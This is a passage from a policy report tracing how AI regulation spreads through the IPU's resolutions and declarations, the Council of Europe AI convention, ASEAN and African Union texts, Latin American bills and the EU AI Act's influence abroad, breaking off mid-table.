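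Delegates also removed much of the draft's urgency. The rapporteurs had asked parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks for AI. Delegates changed this to "adopt or maintain", a phrase from a Swiss amendment, so a parliament that already has a data protection law could argue that it complies by keeping it. They also changed a request to "urgently review" existing legislation to a request to give the review priority. Following an Indian amendment, they replaced "alarmed" with "noting" in the passage on AI's effects on democracy.

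Criticism of technology companies became sharper. South Korea wanted to blame only "certain" companies for lobbying in their own interest, and India wanted to replace the complaint with a line about the need for companies to collaborate. Neither change went through. The adopted text still expresses alarm at the lobbying and adds German and Thai complaints about companies' control of training data and their manipulation of personal data. Governments can easily accept such criticism because it doesn't oblige them to legislate.

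Delegates extended one of the draft's introductory paragraphs to say that any initiative to regulate AI should recognise national sovereignty. Governments that don't want to adopt a foreign AI rule can now cite the IPU in their defence.

Bahrain's disclosure clause comes closest to imposing a duty on AI developers. It does not specify who would write the standards or whether they would be legally binding. "Companies" could mean the providers that develop AI systems, the deployers that use them, or both, and a company might meet the requirement with anything from a paragraph on its website to a full technical file. Because it leaves so much open, the clause is a principle rather than a model in Weyland's terms.

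The Thai clause may have drawn on the EU's AI Act. It asks parliaments to tackle "unacceptable AI practices" and gives biometric categorisation as an example. This wording resembles the Act, which prohibits a list of "AI practices" that pose an unacceptable risk, including some forms of biometric categorisation. If the Thai delegation did borrow from the Act, the clause is weaker than the original, since it only asks parliaments to "accelerate efforts to tackle" the practices. Confirming the borrowing would require asking the drafters.

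One request matches none of the delegations' amendments and probably came from the Forum of Women Parliamentarians. It deals with gender-based violence that AI generates or facilitates, and its proposals are unusually practical: better content moderation, accessible reporting mechanisms and procedures for removing illegal content. The reporting mechanisms are for complaints from victims, not for incident reports that companies would send to an authority.

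None of the 26 delegations proposed incident reporting by companies, outside testing of dangerous abilities or a compute threshold, so these provisions were not dropped to reach consensus. Nine of the delegations came from EU member states, where the AI Act had entered into force two months earlier with rules on serious incidents and a compute threshold.

### What members do with a resolution at home

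Under the IPU's statutes, members have a duty to submit its resolutions to their own parliaments, pass them to their governments and encourage their implementation. The statutes don't oblige members to change any law, and they give each parliament a sovereign right to organise its own participation.

Every year the IPU asks a rotating group of members what they have done. The *Annual Members' reporting exercise* (2024) covers answers from 30 of the 37 parliaments due to report and from eight volunteers. About three-quarters had informed their own members of the previous year's results, and 41 percent had debated their participation. Thirty-eight percent, or about 14 parliaments, said they had passed legislation, adopted decisions or taken other action in response to IPU texts, compared with 28 percent in 2021 and 40 percent in 2023.

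These answers probably overstate the IPU's influence, because parliaments that reply are likely to be more active than those that don't, and "some other action" is a broad category. The examples also vary in quality. Madagascar's is fairly convincing, because an IPU resolution of March 2023 encouraged parliaments to ratify existing treaties on cybercrime, and Madagascar joined the African Union's convention on cyber security in 2024. Australia's parliament reported that it had set up a National Anti-Corruption Commission in line with an IPU declaration of October 2023, but the commission had opened that July, so its agreement with the declaration doesn't show that the IPU influenced it.

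The IPU collected these answers before it adopted the AI resolution, so they indicate only how its resolutions fare in general. The committee scheduled a debate on the AI resolution's implementation for April 2025, and then turned to follow-up texts and events.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Geneva

In November 2025, more than 200 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from 65 countries met in Kuala Lumpur. The organisers were the Malaysian parliament, the IPU, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), a network of 180 national, state and provincial legislatures. The participants adopted the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), which builds on the 2024 resolution and makes 13 recommendations.

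All 13 recommendations are addressed to parliaments, and most concern parliaments' own knowledge and organisation, such as training members, finding expert advisers, creating committees to scrutinise AI and checking progress on national AI strategies. Legislation comes up in only a few places. The Declaration recommends that parties agree on rules for AI in political life, with regulation "where appropriate". It also recommends that parliaments examine sector-specific rules and check whether their data protection, privacy, anti-discrimination and cybersecurity laws need strengthening. None of the recommendations calls for parliaments to regulate AI developers, so the Declaration is weaker on this point than the resolution it builds on.

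In April 2026 in Istanbul, the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its first request is that members carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations. A committee motion carries less weight than a resolution of the full assembly.

Parliamentarians then attended three UN-linked meetings on AI in Geneva in July 2026. The IPU (2026) reported that they discussed oversight, national strategies and the shortage of technical advice, especially in the Global South. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) adds that many parliaments can't get the expertise they need to assess the risks of new technologies. Neither organisation reported an agreed text.

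In October 2026, UNDP published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note for parliaments and the organisations that support them. It outlines what worries parliaments about AI, how they have begun to act and what help they need.

The table compares the four stages in which legislators took part.

| Stage | What parliaments should do | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, October 2024 | Adopt or maintain AI laws, review existing ones, act against deepfake intimate images | Standards that require companies to disclose data use and decision-making, with no legal form or enforcer |
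| Kuala Lumpur Declaration, November 2025 | Build expertise, review existing laws, scrutinise national strategies, agree on rules for AI in politics | None |
| Istanbul motion, April 2026 | Carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name participants for exchanges, join international processes, train members and staff | None |
| Geneva events, July 2026 | Shape, fund and oversee national AI strategies, turn international commitments into law | None in the organisers' accounts |

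The requests shifted from the content of AI law to parliaments' ability to handle the subject. There is a good case for this, because a parliament without technical advisers is poorly placed to judge a government's AI bill, let alone write its own. A lack of expertise was a recurring complaint in Geneva, and few members would object to training. But a legislator who wants to regulate AI developers will find less to copy in the later texts than in the first one. None of them is a model law, a draft statute that a parliament can copy or adapt.

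The last Kuala Lumpur recommendation proposes a shared AI platform for parliaments, with a common core and parts that each country can adapt, to help staff with scrutiny, policy development and drafting legislation. If many parliaments drafted their AI bills with the same software, similar clauses could appear in countries whose politicians had never met. This would be a new version of Galton's problem, with the software as the common origin of the similar clauses.

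The Declaration also called on all parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026 and on the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. The organisers do not appear to have published one.

### Red lines and extreme risks

The Declaration's strongest demand is in its opening statement, where the participants ask governments, companies and others to agree rapidly on safety measures and on the "red lines" that AI cannot be allowed to cross, but don't say what these lines are.

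The Global Call for AI Red Lines had begun using the phrase two months earlier, when it launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its supporters want governments to sign a binding agreement that bans outright building or using AI for certain purposes. The Declaration may have taken the phrase from this campaign, although European campaigners had also used it during the debate over the AI Act. The Declaration does not call for a binding agreement.

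The IPU has since addressed the campaign's subject directly, with a webinar for legislators, *Extreme risks from AI*, and an issue brief on the same topic. The webinar's programme lists four dangers: AI that can carry out cyberattacks, including against nuclear command systems; AI that helps non-experts make biological or chemical weapons; mass manipulation that undermines democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. These dangers are much closer to the concerns behind the newer American state laws than anything in the 2024 resolution is. The IPU describes the campaign's demands without adopting them. It asks parliaments to draw political and public attention to unacceptable risks and to press for urgent action.

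The speakers may be more important than the programme. They included Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who was one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, and Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who is sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Congress may not belong to the IPU, but its members can still take part in IPU events. The panel also included legislators from Canada and Romania, a former legislator from Costa Rica, and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which works on AI safety diplomacy.

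A conversation between Benifei and Trahan could carry a particular clause from one legislature to another, which a resolution adopted by 129 delegations is unlikely to do. So far there is no evidence that such a conversation has done so. According to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026), Trahan's bill would create a federal regulator but set no binding safety standards. It has not become law. If a later version used the AI Act's definitions, the connection would be worth investigating.

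### One delegation's report to Nairobi

Kenya sent one senator (Enoch Wambua), one member of its National Assembly and two officials to Kuala Lumpur. In February 2026 they submitted the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) to the Speaker, "for noting and necessary action". The report summarises the sessions and reprints the Declaration with all 13 recommendations, as the IPU expects its members to do after an assembly.

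The summaries are more specific than the Declaration. In the session on international cooperation, participants named four practices they believed most countries would agree to ban: autonomous weapons, unrestricted biometric surveillance, deepfake impersonation, and AI designed to exploit people's vulnerabilities. They also noted that countries have no accepted definition of an "AI incident" and no common procedure for reporting one, and they called for emergency plans for large AI failures. In another session, they discussed impact assessments, audit trails, and how to divide responsibility clearly between the companies that build and supply AI systems.

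Little of this got into the Declaration. It mentioned red lines without naming the four bans, and it left out the discussion of incidents, apart from a general call for accountability measures. The delegation's notes therefore gave legislators at home more to work with than the official text did. This is a reason not to judge a parliamentary network only by the documents it adopts.

Wambua's contribution in Kuala Lumpur was mostly about parliament's own use of AI, such as summarising committee reports, searching the record of debates and producing subtitles faster. He also pointed out that legislation in Kenya, as in many other countries, was developing more slowly than the technology. The report's conclusion recommends that the Kenyan parliament adopt a long-term roadmap for AI readiness.

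There is no known link between this report and Kenya's AI bill. The 13 recommendations contain almost nothing that a bill could repeat, so their influence would be hard to detect even if a sponsor had read them closely. The session summaries would be easier to recognise, because a bill with the same four bans, or with an emergency plan for AI failures, might have drawn on the Kuala Lumpur conference. But the EU's AI Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities and restricts biometric surveillance, so matching bans could equally have come from that law. An explanatory memorandum that cited the conference, or evidence that one of the four delegates had worked on the bill, would settle the question.

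Other delegations also reported back. The Parliament of Tonga published a summary of the recommendations. The Senedd's *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, from the Welsh parliament, describes a Welsh delegate's warning against treating AI as an autopilot and notes that the Senedd's risk register already covers over-reliance on automated tools. As in Kenya, the delegates took a strong interest in how their own institution should use AI, which parliaments can act on without a bill, government support or a majority.

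### Counting activity

The IPU first compiled its public list of parliaments' actions on AI in February 2025 and updates it every month. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) listed 57 countries in December 2025, 67 in April 2026 and 68 by 25 May 2026. The Istanbul motion noted with encouragement that more than 60 parliaments had taken "significant action" on AI.

The number is a poor measure of how far rules have spread, because almost any activity puts a country on the list. Algeria's entry includes a seminar on AI and cybercrime. Burkina Faso's describes a question to a minister and a bill that the government has yet to submit. Both count the same as Colombia, which in July 2025 enacted a law with heavier penalties for AI-based identity fraud. The total can also rise without any new activity, because parliaments supply the information and a country may be added when its parliament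 starts reporting.

Some entries are out of date. Canada's entry describes a parliamentary committee as still discussing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that government bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had parliament prorogued.

Where the IPU mentions foreign influence, it credits the EU. It states that the AI Act influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye and inspired the broad AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024. The first 14 entries in alphabetical order, from Algeria to Cyprus, contain no law or bill that the IPU attributes to its own resolution.

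The new deepfake laws on the list would probably look much the same if the IPU had never met, even though the resolution's clearest call for legislation concerns deepfake intimate images. Deepfakes are a common subject of the new laws. Chile, Colombia and Cyprus have all passed laws that deal with them since the IPU adopted its resolution, and a Belgian bill of May 2026 covers sexual deepfakes in particular. But Bahrain's upper house approved a ban on manipulating content without consent in April 2024, three months before the rapporteurs published their draft. The same image tools reached all these countries at about the same time, and legislators faced similar complaints from victims.

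Romania's delegation, by contrast, proposed in 2024 that parliaments set up specialised bodies to keep up with technology, and the IPU included the idea in the resolution. By July 2026, Romania had a proposal for its own parliamentary committee on AI. As with the Norwegian youth wing's text on AI, the people who brought an idea to an international body may simply be carrying it out at home.

The annual survey is better suited to detecting influence, because the IPU asks members directly what they did as a result of its texts. However, each member reports only once every four years, so the first full round of reports since the AI resolution will not be complete until 2028.

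## Regional organisations outside the EU

Unlike parliamentary networks, which can only recommend rules, regional organisations bring together governments that can bind themselves by treaty. On AI, they have mostly chosen non-binding instruments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The African Union (AU) published a continental strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide.

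An EU regulation applies to companies in every member state without any national law. The texts in the table all need further steps.

| Text | Legal form | What has to happen before it binds a company |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty | Enough states ratify it, and each then relies on existing law or passes new law |
| AU Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Non-binding strategy | A government writes a law of its own |
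| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 | Voluntary guidance | A government turns the guidance into law |
| Santiago Declaration, Latin America and the Caribbean, 2023 | Ministerial declaration | A government writes a law of its own |

Soft law is also the norm among better-known international texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 AI documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and August 2025, of which only the EU AI Act is a regulation. The researchers coded six documents by hand, ran topic-modelling software on all 13 and identified 157 concepts. The paper recommends moving beyond high-level principles towards closer coordination. But eight of the documents came from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The study can't show whether the AU, ASEAN or Latin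 America want something different, because it includes no texts from those regions.

### Negotiating the Council of Europe's convention

In 2019 the Council of Europe's member governments set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. Its December 2020 report compared an ordinary convention, which would impose concrete obligations and give people rights, with a framework convention, which would set out broad principles and leave states wide discretion in applying them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) lists the report's three arguments for a framework: detailed rules might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. Governments chose the framework before negotiating the text, which in Weyland's terms meant choosing a principle over a model.

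A second committee negotiated the text in ten plenary sessions between 2022 and March 2024. Unlike the IPU, it didn't publish who proposed what. A drafting group settled the contentious points in confidential meetings, and the public records of the plenaries omit the positions of individual states. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published some governments' comments on the first draft, but for most clauses outsiders can't tell which country wanted them.

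Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI convention. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. None was African, and Schwab and colleagues point out that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after governments had adopted the convention. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

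The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty lists the outside texts that negotiators took into account, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU AI Act. The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. Negotiators chose this definition partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms. The AI Act's definition is very similar, so a national law with this wording could have taken it from the OECD, the treaty or the AI Act.

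The treaty opened for signature a month after the AI Act came into force, and Eunews (2024) described it as following closely behind the EU's law. But the AI Act is largely a product safety law that sorts systems into levels of risk, while the treaty has neither product rules nor risk levels.

### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Many of its obligations require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, a state can comply by keeping its existing laws, and the measures may include guidance and other non-binding steps. A month later, a Swiss amendment added the same phrase to the IPU's resolution. Switzerland is a Council member, but the phrase is common in treaties, so the wording may have come from elsewhere.

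The table sets the convention against the eight kinds of provision that AI laws tend to contain.

| Kind of provision | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban |
| High-risk systems | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, scaled to their severity and probability |
| General-purpose models | Nothing specific |
| Testing | Require tests before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate" |
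| Incident reporting | Nothing specific for companies |
| Labelling | Have adequate transparency rules, including for identifying AI-generated content |
| Liability | Ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies |
| Regulator | Set up or designate independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources |

The clause on oversight is one of the firmest, since it lacks the qualifier "where appropriate". The clauses on remedies are also fairly exact. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to. The clause on bans is much weaker, because a government could consider a ban, decide against it and still comply.

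The convention does little to regulate the most capable models. It doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A rule requiring developers to look for dangerous abilities while building a model would therefore have to come from national law, which the convention allows to be stricter.

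The treaty is also less strict about companies than about public authorities. Parties must apply it to public bodies and to firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims. For other firms, parties must "address risks and impacts" and declare how they will do so. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these firms or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private firms, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The same article could therefore lead to a legal duty for firms in Norway but only a voluntary code in Ukraine.

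National security was another point of dispute. ECNL (2023), a European civil society organisation, argued during the negotiations that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for security reasons if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. It said these treaties gave no basis for a blanket exception. The final text still does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and also criticises the unclear duty on private firms.

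Under the national security exemption, governments can skip the convention's requirements for risk assessment, documentation and oversight, but their security activities must still respect human rights law. The convention covers ordinary policing that doesn't involve national security, as well as systems that also have a civilian use. It would apply to police who use facial recognition to find shoplifters, but an intelligence service could use the same software without having to follow the convention.

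Stoyanova compared the published drafts with the earlier study and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, notably by regulating private firms only indirectly. But she doesn't think the lack of risk categories makes the obligations weak, since parties have to keep AI consistent with human rights law whatever a system's risk level. She also thinks judges at the European Court of Human Rights could rely on the AI principles without waiting for a parliament to legislate, because the court often cites other Council treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. This would matter only for the Council's members, as the court can't hear cases against Japan or Uruguay.

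### One ratification

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

*Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (European Interest, 2026) reported that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU, which already had its own, stricter law, is the only party to have ratified so far. Ratification changed little inside the EU because the AI Act and other existing EU laws will implement the convention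 there, as a draft declaration in the Commission's proposal (EU Monitor copy) had already stated.

Fifteen of the signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention are Council members. The most recent is Albania, whose signature the Council recorded on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Seven of the fifteen, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, are candidates for EU membership. They will have to adopt the AI Act if they join, so it will be hard to attribute any AI laws they pass to the convention.

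The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, all of which helped to negotiate the text. The remaining six outside negotiators have not signed. Four of them are Latin American, so Uruguay is the only one of the region's five participants to have signed. No African, Southeast Asian or Gulf state has signed. Armenia is the only signatory from the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc.

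### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN released its AI guide in February 2024 for both companies and governments. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the guide's seven principles, which are close to the OECD's, its case studies, and its template for assessing the risks of an AI system. The guide suits companies better than governments because a company can fill in the template without waiting for a law.

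The guide sorts systems into three levels by how severe and how probable the harm would be, and the level determines how much human control is needed. A minimal-risk system can run with very little oversight. At medium risk, a person steps in where the sector or type of system calls for it, and at high risk, a person keeps control at all times. None of the three levels matches the AI Act's unacceptable-risk category, so a government that copied them would not be adopting any prohibitions.

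Singapore, like the OECD, probably influenced the guide. Its 2019 framework for AI governance also tied human oversight to the severity and probability of harm, and Singapore hosted the ministers' meeting that released the guide. One member's national guidance may therefore have become the region's, much as a Norwegian youth wing's text became a resolution of the socialist youth.

Evidence that the guide has influenced other members is weaker. Malaysia's AI Governance and Ethics Guidelines have almost the same title as ASEAN's guide, but two documents about AI ethics could easily have similar titles. A copied risk template would be better evidence. Okolo and Raji expect uneven uptake because ASEAN's members differ in wealth, political system and readiness for AI.

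### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy at a July 2024 meeting in Ghana, after dozens of experts from across the continent had contributed. The strategy is mostly industrial policy rather than regulation, and covers five areas: skills and infrastructure, the benefits of AI for development, reducing risks, cooperation with industry, and cooperation between countries.

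Its treatment of risk is the part that differs most from European texts. The AI Act grades systems by how dangerous their use is. The AU instead groups risks by what they threaten:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water
- system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
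- risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity.

Okolo and Raji link the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it by foreign companies. They also report that the African Union (AU) strategy refers to existing international frameworks and shares some language with the AI Act. In their view, the strategy lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument, but the AU has not yet adopted one.

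By July 2025, thirteen African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies. Some came before the African Union (AU) strategy, and Egypt already had its second, so ideas may have spread from national governments to the AU as well as the other way. Kenya's strategy and Egypt's second one both begin in 2025. If either had borrowed from the AU, the AU's four risk groups would be the easiest sign to recognise.

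National bills show little sign of the AU strategy's influence. In December 2024, five months after the AU endorsed the strategy, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. One of them, which Okolo and Raji examined closely, covers privacy, discrimination and safety but has no provisions on sustainability, the AU's most distinctive concern. The bill dates from 2023, so its sponsors could not have used the strategy when they drafted it, though legislators could have added sustainability later. Schwab and colleagues found in 2026 that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The AU strategy is not binding and sets no such duties, so they must have another source.

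African governments also endorsed a newer text, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. The declaration has the support of 49 of the AU's 55 members and proposes a $60 billion fund for AI businesses and infrastructure. It has far broader support than the Council of Europe's convention but imposes much weaker legal obligations.

### Latin America, the Pacific and Eurasia

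The Santiago Declaration came out of a ministerial summit that Chile hosted in October 2023. It adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation and adds the region's concern for indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage. The summit also led to a proposal for an intergovernmental council on AI, and ministers met again in Montevideo a year later.

The Santiago Declaration contains no risk categories, but several bills in the region do. Chile's sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and no risk, Mexico's 2024 bill uses unacceptable, high and low, and Brazil's separates excessive from high. Argentina's is also risk-based. Legislators could take principles from the declaration, but they apparently looked elsewhere for a statute's structure. The bills' categories closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, though matching labels alone don't prove copying.

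Pacific island states are at an earlier stage. Their ministers' 2023 Lagatoi Declaration covers digital development in general, and Fiji plans a national AI framework by 2027. The parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, writes model laws, including one on AI technologies in 2025. National drafters can copy clauses from these laws.

### Four African countries and the EU's rules

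If governments import European-style rules, domestic companies and regulators have to be able to work with them. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, studied this problem in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They compared laws and official documents and applied the same business scenarios to each country. In one scenario, a local financial technology firm supplies credit scores to a bank in the EU. In another, an African bank buys its AI system from a European vendor.

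All four countries have data protection law, financial supervision and some form of national AI policy. Okoro and Radeljić describe the main difficulty as fragmentation. A bank may assess privacy under one law, operational risk under another and cybersecurity under a third, without any process for deciding whether a system counts as high-risk under the AI Act or whether it is the provider or the deployer. The emphasis differs by country:

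| Country | Main task, according to Okoro and Radeljić |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Link well-established corporate governance to the classification of AI systems |
| Nigeria | Coordinate fast-moving AI policy with rules for particular sectors |
| Kenya | Turn existing controls on digital finance into evidence about AI |
| Egypt | Coordinate AI strategy, financial regulation and cross-border contracts |

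Lack of access to evidence may be a bigger obstacle than lack of a policy. A well-run bank can't show how its credit model was tested if a foreign vendor won't release the records. A technically strong start-up may have the test results but no paperwork assigning responsibility for them.

The study is useful mainly for companies that deal with Europe. It uses documents and hypothetical cases, so it doesn't measure how many firms could comply, and it presents the four countries as contrasting examples, not as a sample of Africa. It also leaves open whether the four governments could enforce an EU-style law of their own. Even if a Nairobi company could produce a technical file for a German customer, a Kenyan regulator would still need staff able to read such files.

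### Whose standards?

Supporters of regional bodies see them as the most practical way for poorer countries to influence AI rules. Few of these countries host leading developers or can afford large teams of specialists. Working together lets them share expertise, avoid duplicating work and negotiate with more weight. Okolo and Raji, who take this view, argue that frameworks such as the AI Act and the OECD principles have gained influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and they see regional strategies as a counterweight.

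Critics of imported rules worry that a regional label can hide where the rules came from. A framework designed for Europe may not fit another society's norms or economy, and may require a regulator with money and technical staff. Some African scholars call for a "decolonial" approach to AI governance, which reduces the influence of rich countries' frameworks. Okolo and Raji report that Rwanda adopted this approach in its national strategy.

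Whether a standard is imported depends partly on who had a say in writing it. ASEAN's principles resemble those of the OECD, which had no Southeast Asian member in 2024. The Santiago principles also come from an international body, UNESCO, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that 193 countries committed themselves to its recommendation, including Latin American ones, so it is harder to call that text foreign to the region.

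The burden of importing a standard also depends on the kind of rule. A government can easily endorse "transparency" and interpret it locally, but compulsory risk files and independent audits need people to write, read and check them. The critics' warning about capacity therefore applies most strongly to these requirements.

On present evidence, both sides have a point, but about different documents. The AU strategy shows that a regional body can set its own definition of risk. But that definition has no legal force, and the risk levels in Latin American bills resemble European ones, even though the region's declaration contains none. The supporters' case would be much stronger if a country wrote a category from the AU strategy, such as environmental risk, into enforceable law.

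The Council of Europe's convention offers African states a different kind of influence. Once it is in force, countries that didn't help negotiate it can join by invitation. As parties, Cameroon and Ghana could take part in the conference that recommends how to interpret the treaty and considers amendments. Like all parties from outside the Council, they would also have to help pay for the conference.

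## The European Union's AI Act as a template

Regional bodies outside the EU have mostly given their members principles. A government that wants a whole statute to adapt, with risk categories, deadlines and fines, is more likely to consult the EU's AI Act.

The Act sets duties according to how people use an AI system and how capable the underlying model is. It bans a short list of practices and puts strict duties on high-risk systems, which either have a listed use, such as hiring or border control, or are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and deployers must label deepfakes, as World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* summarises. Providers of general-purpose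 models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act classes the most capable of these models, identified mainly by a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Berlin think tank interface says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. New models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

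### Firms and states

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" and described two forms of it. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU standards to their products everywhere. In the *de jure* form, other states write EU standards into their own laws.

If a company applies an EU rule worldwide, a user in Nairobi benefits without any Kenyan law, but no Kenyan regulator can enforce the rule and the company can drop it at any time. If Kenya's parliament passes the rule, a Kenyan regulator can enforce it, and it stays in force until parliament changes it, whatever the EU does. Either can happen without the other. Legislators can copy a rule that no company applies outside Europe, and they may see no need to pass one that every large company already follows.

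Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for treating firms' adoption of EU rules as an endorsement of European values. Meta rebuilt its data handling to comply with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, because breaking the rules was expensive. Rules can spread as widely through fear of fines as through admiration, so the objection does not refute the Brussels effect. It does suggest that how seriously firms take the AI Act will depend on how strictly the EU enforces it.

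### Testing Bradford's conditions on AI

The *de facto* form depends on five conditions, which *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) discusses in relation to AI. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it and a preference for strict rules. The companies it regulates must be "inelastic", meaning they can't easily move their business out of its reach. Their products must also be "non-divisible", meaning a separate version for Europe would cost too much.

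The EU market is large enough to give the biggest companies a reason to follow EU law. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, according to Mei and Broyde. A start-up outside the EU that sells only in its own country has no such reason, and Crum doubts that a few giants will dominate AI as they have dominated the internet.

The EU's capacity to enforce the Act varies between its parts. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a recall, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* reported. The high-risk rules depend much more on national authorities and technical standards, and both were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards, which were still unfinished three years later. Schwab and colleagues also cite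 Anton Leicht, who criticises the Act as a model for other countries and considers enforcement against leading AI developers politically fragile.

The Act is strict by international comparison, but Crum finds it very procedural and open-ended, which makes it harder for a company abroad to adopt as a finished standard. A limit on a chemical in toys is easier to copy than a duty to manage risk, because the details of that duty are still being prepared.

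Companies can't escape the Act by moving their headquarters, because it applies to anyone who supplies the European market. But they can delay a product's European launch or keep the product out of Europe. The condition therefore holds for a company that needs its European customers, but holds less strongly for one that could do without them for a year. In one of the earlier forecasts that Crum reviews, Alex Engler expects companies to differ widely in how well they can separate their European business from the rest.

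### Can a company comply only in Europe?

Non-divisibility is the most disputed condition. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) describes an AI company's compliance team preparing its first safety report under the Code of Practice. The team can write the report for Europe alone or write one that regulators elsewhere could also accept.

Schwab and colleagues set out Christoph's case that AI compliance is divisible. Under the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data, and keeping a weaker parallel system for other countries then made no economic sense. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can be identical everywhere while only the documents around it change. A company can therefore give European customers a full set of risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models,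 which may eventually need changes to the model itself. EU rules could then influence practice worldwide if the EU specified them early enough.

The opposing argument, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to Iradukunda (2025), is that the Code of Practice becomes a global baseline for the companies that signed it. All its safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would be expensive. The argument is limited because signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

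Both sides assume that a company compares the cost of extending the EU rule to the rest of the world, including slower releases and lost sales, with the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe. The rule spreads when the separate version costs more. These costs differ so much between duties that "AI compliance" is probably too broad a category to call divisible or indivisible as a whole.

| Duty | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
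|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes, by reporting only to European ones |
| Give regulators documents on training and testing | Yes, though sharing them more widely costs little once they exist |
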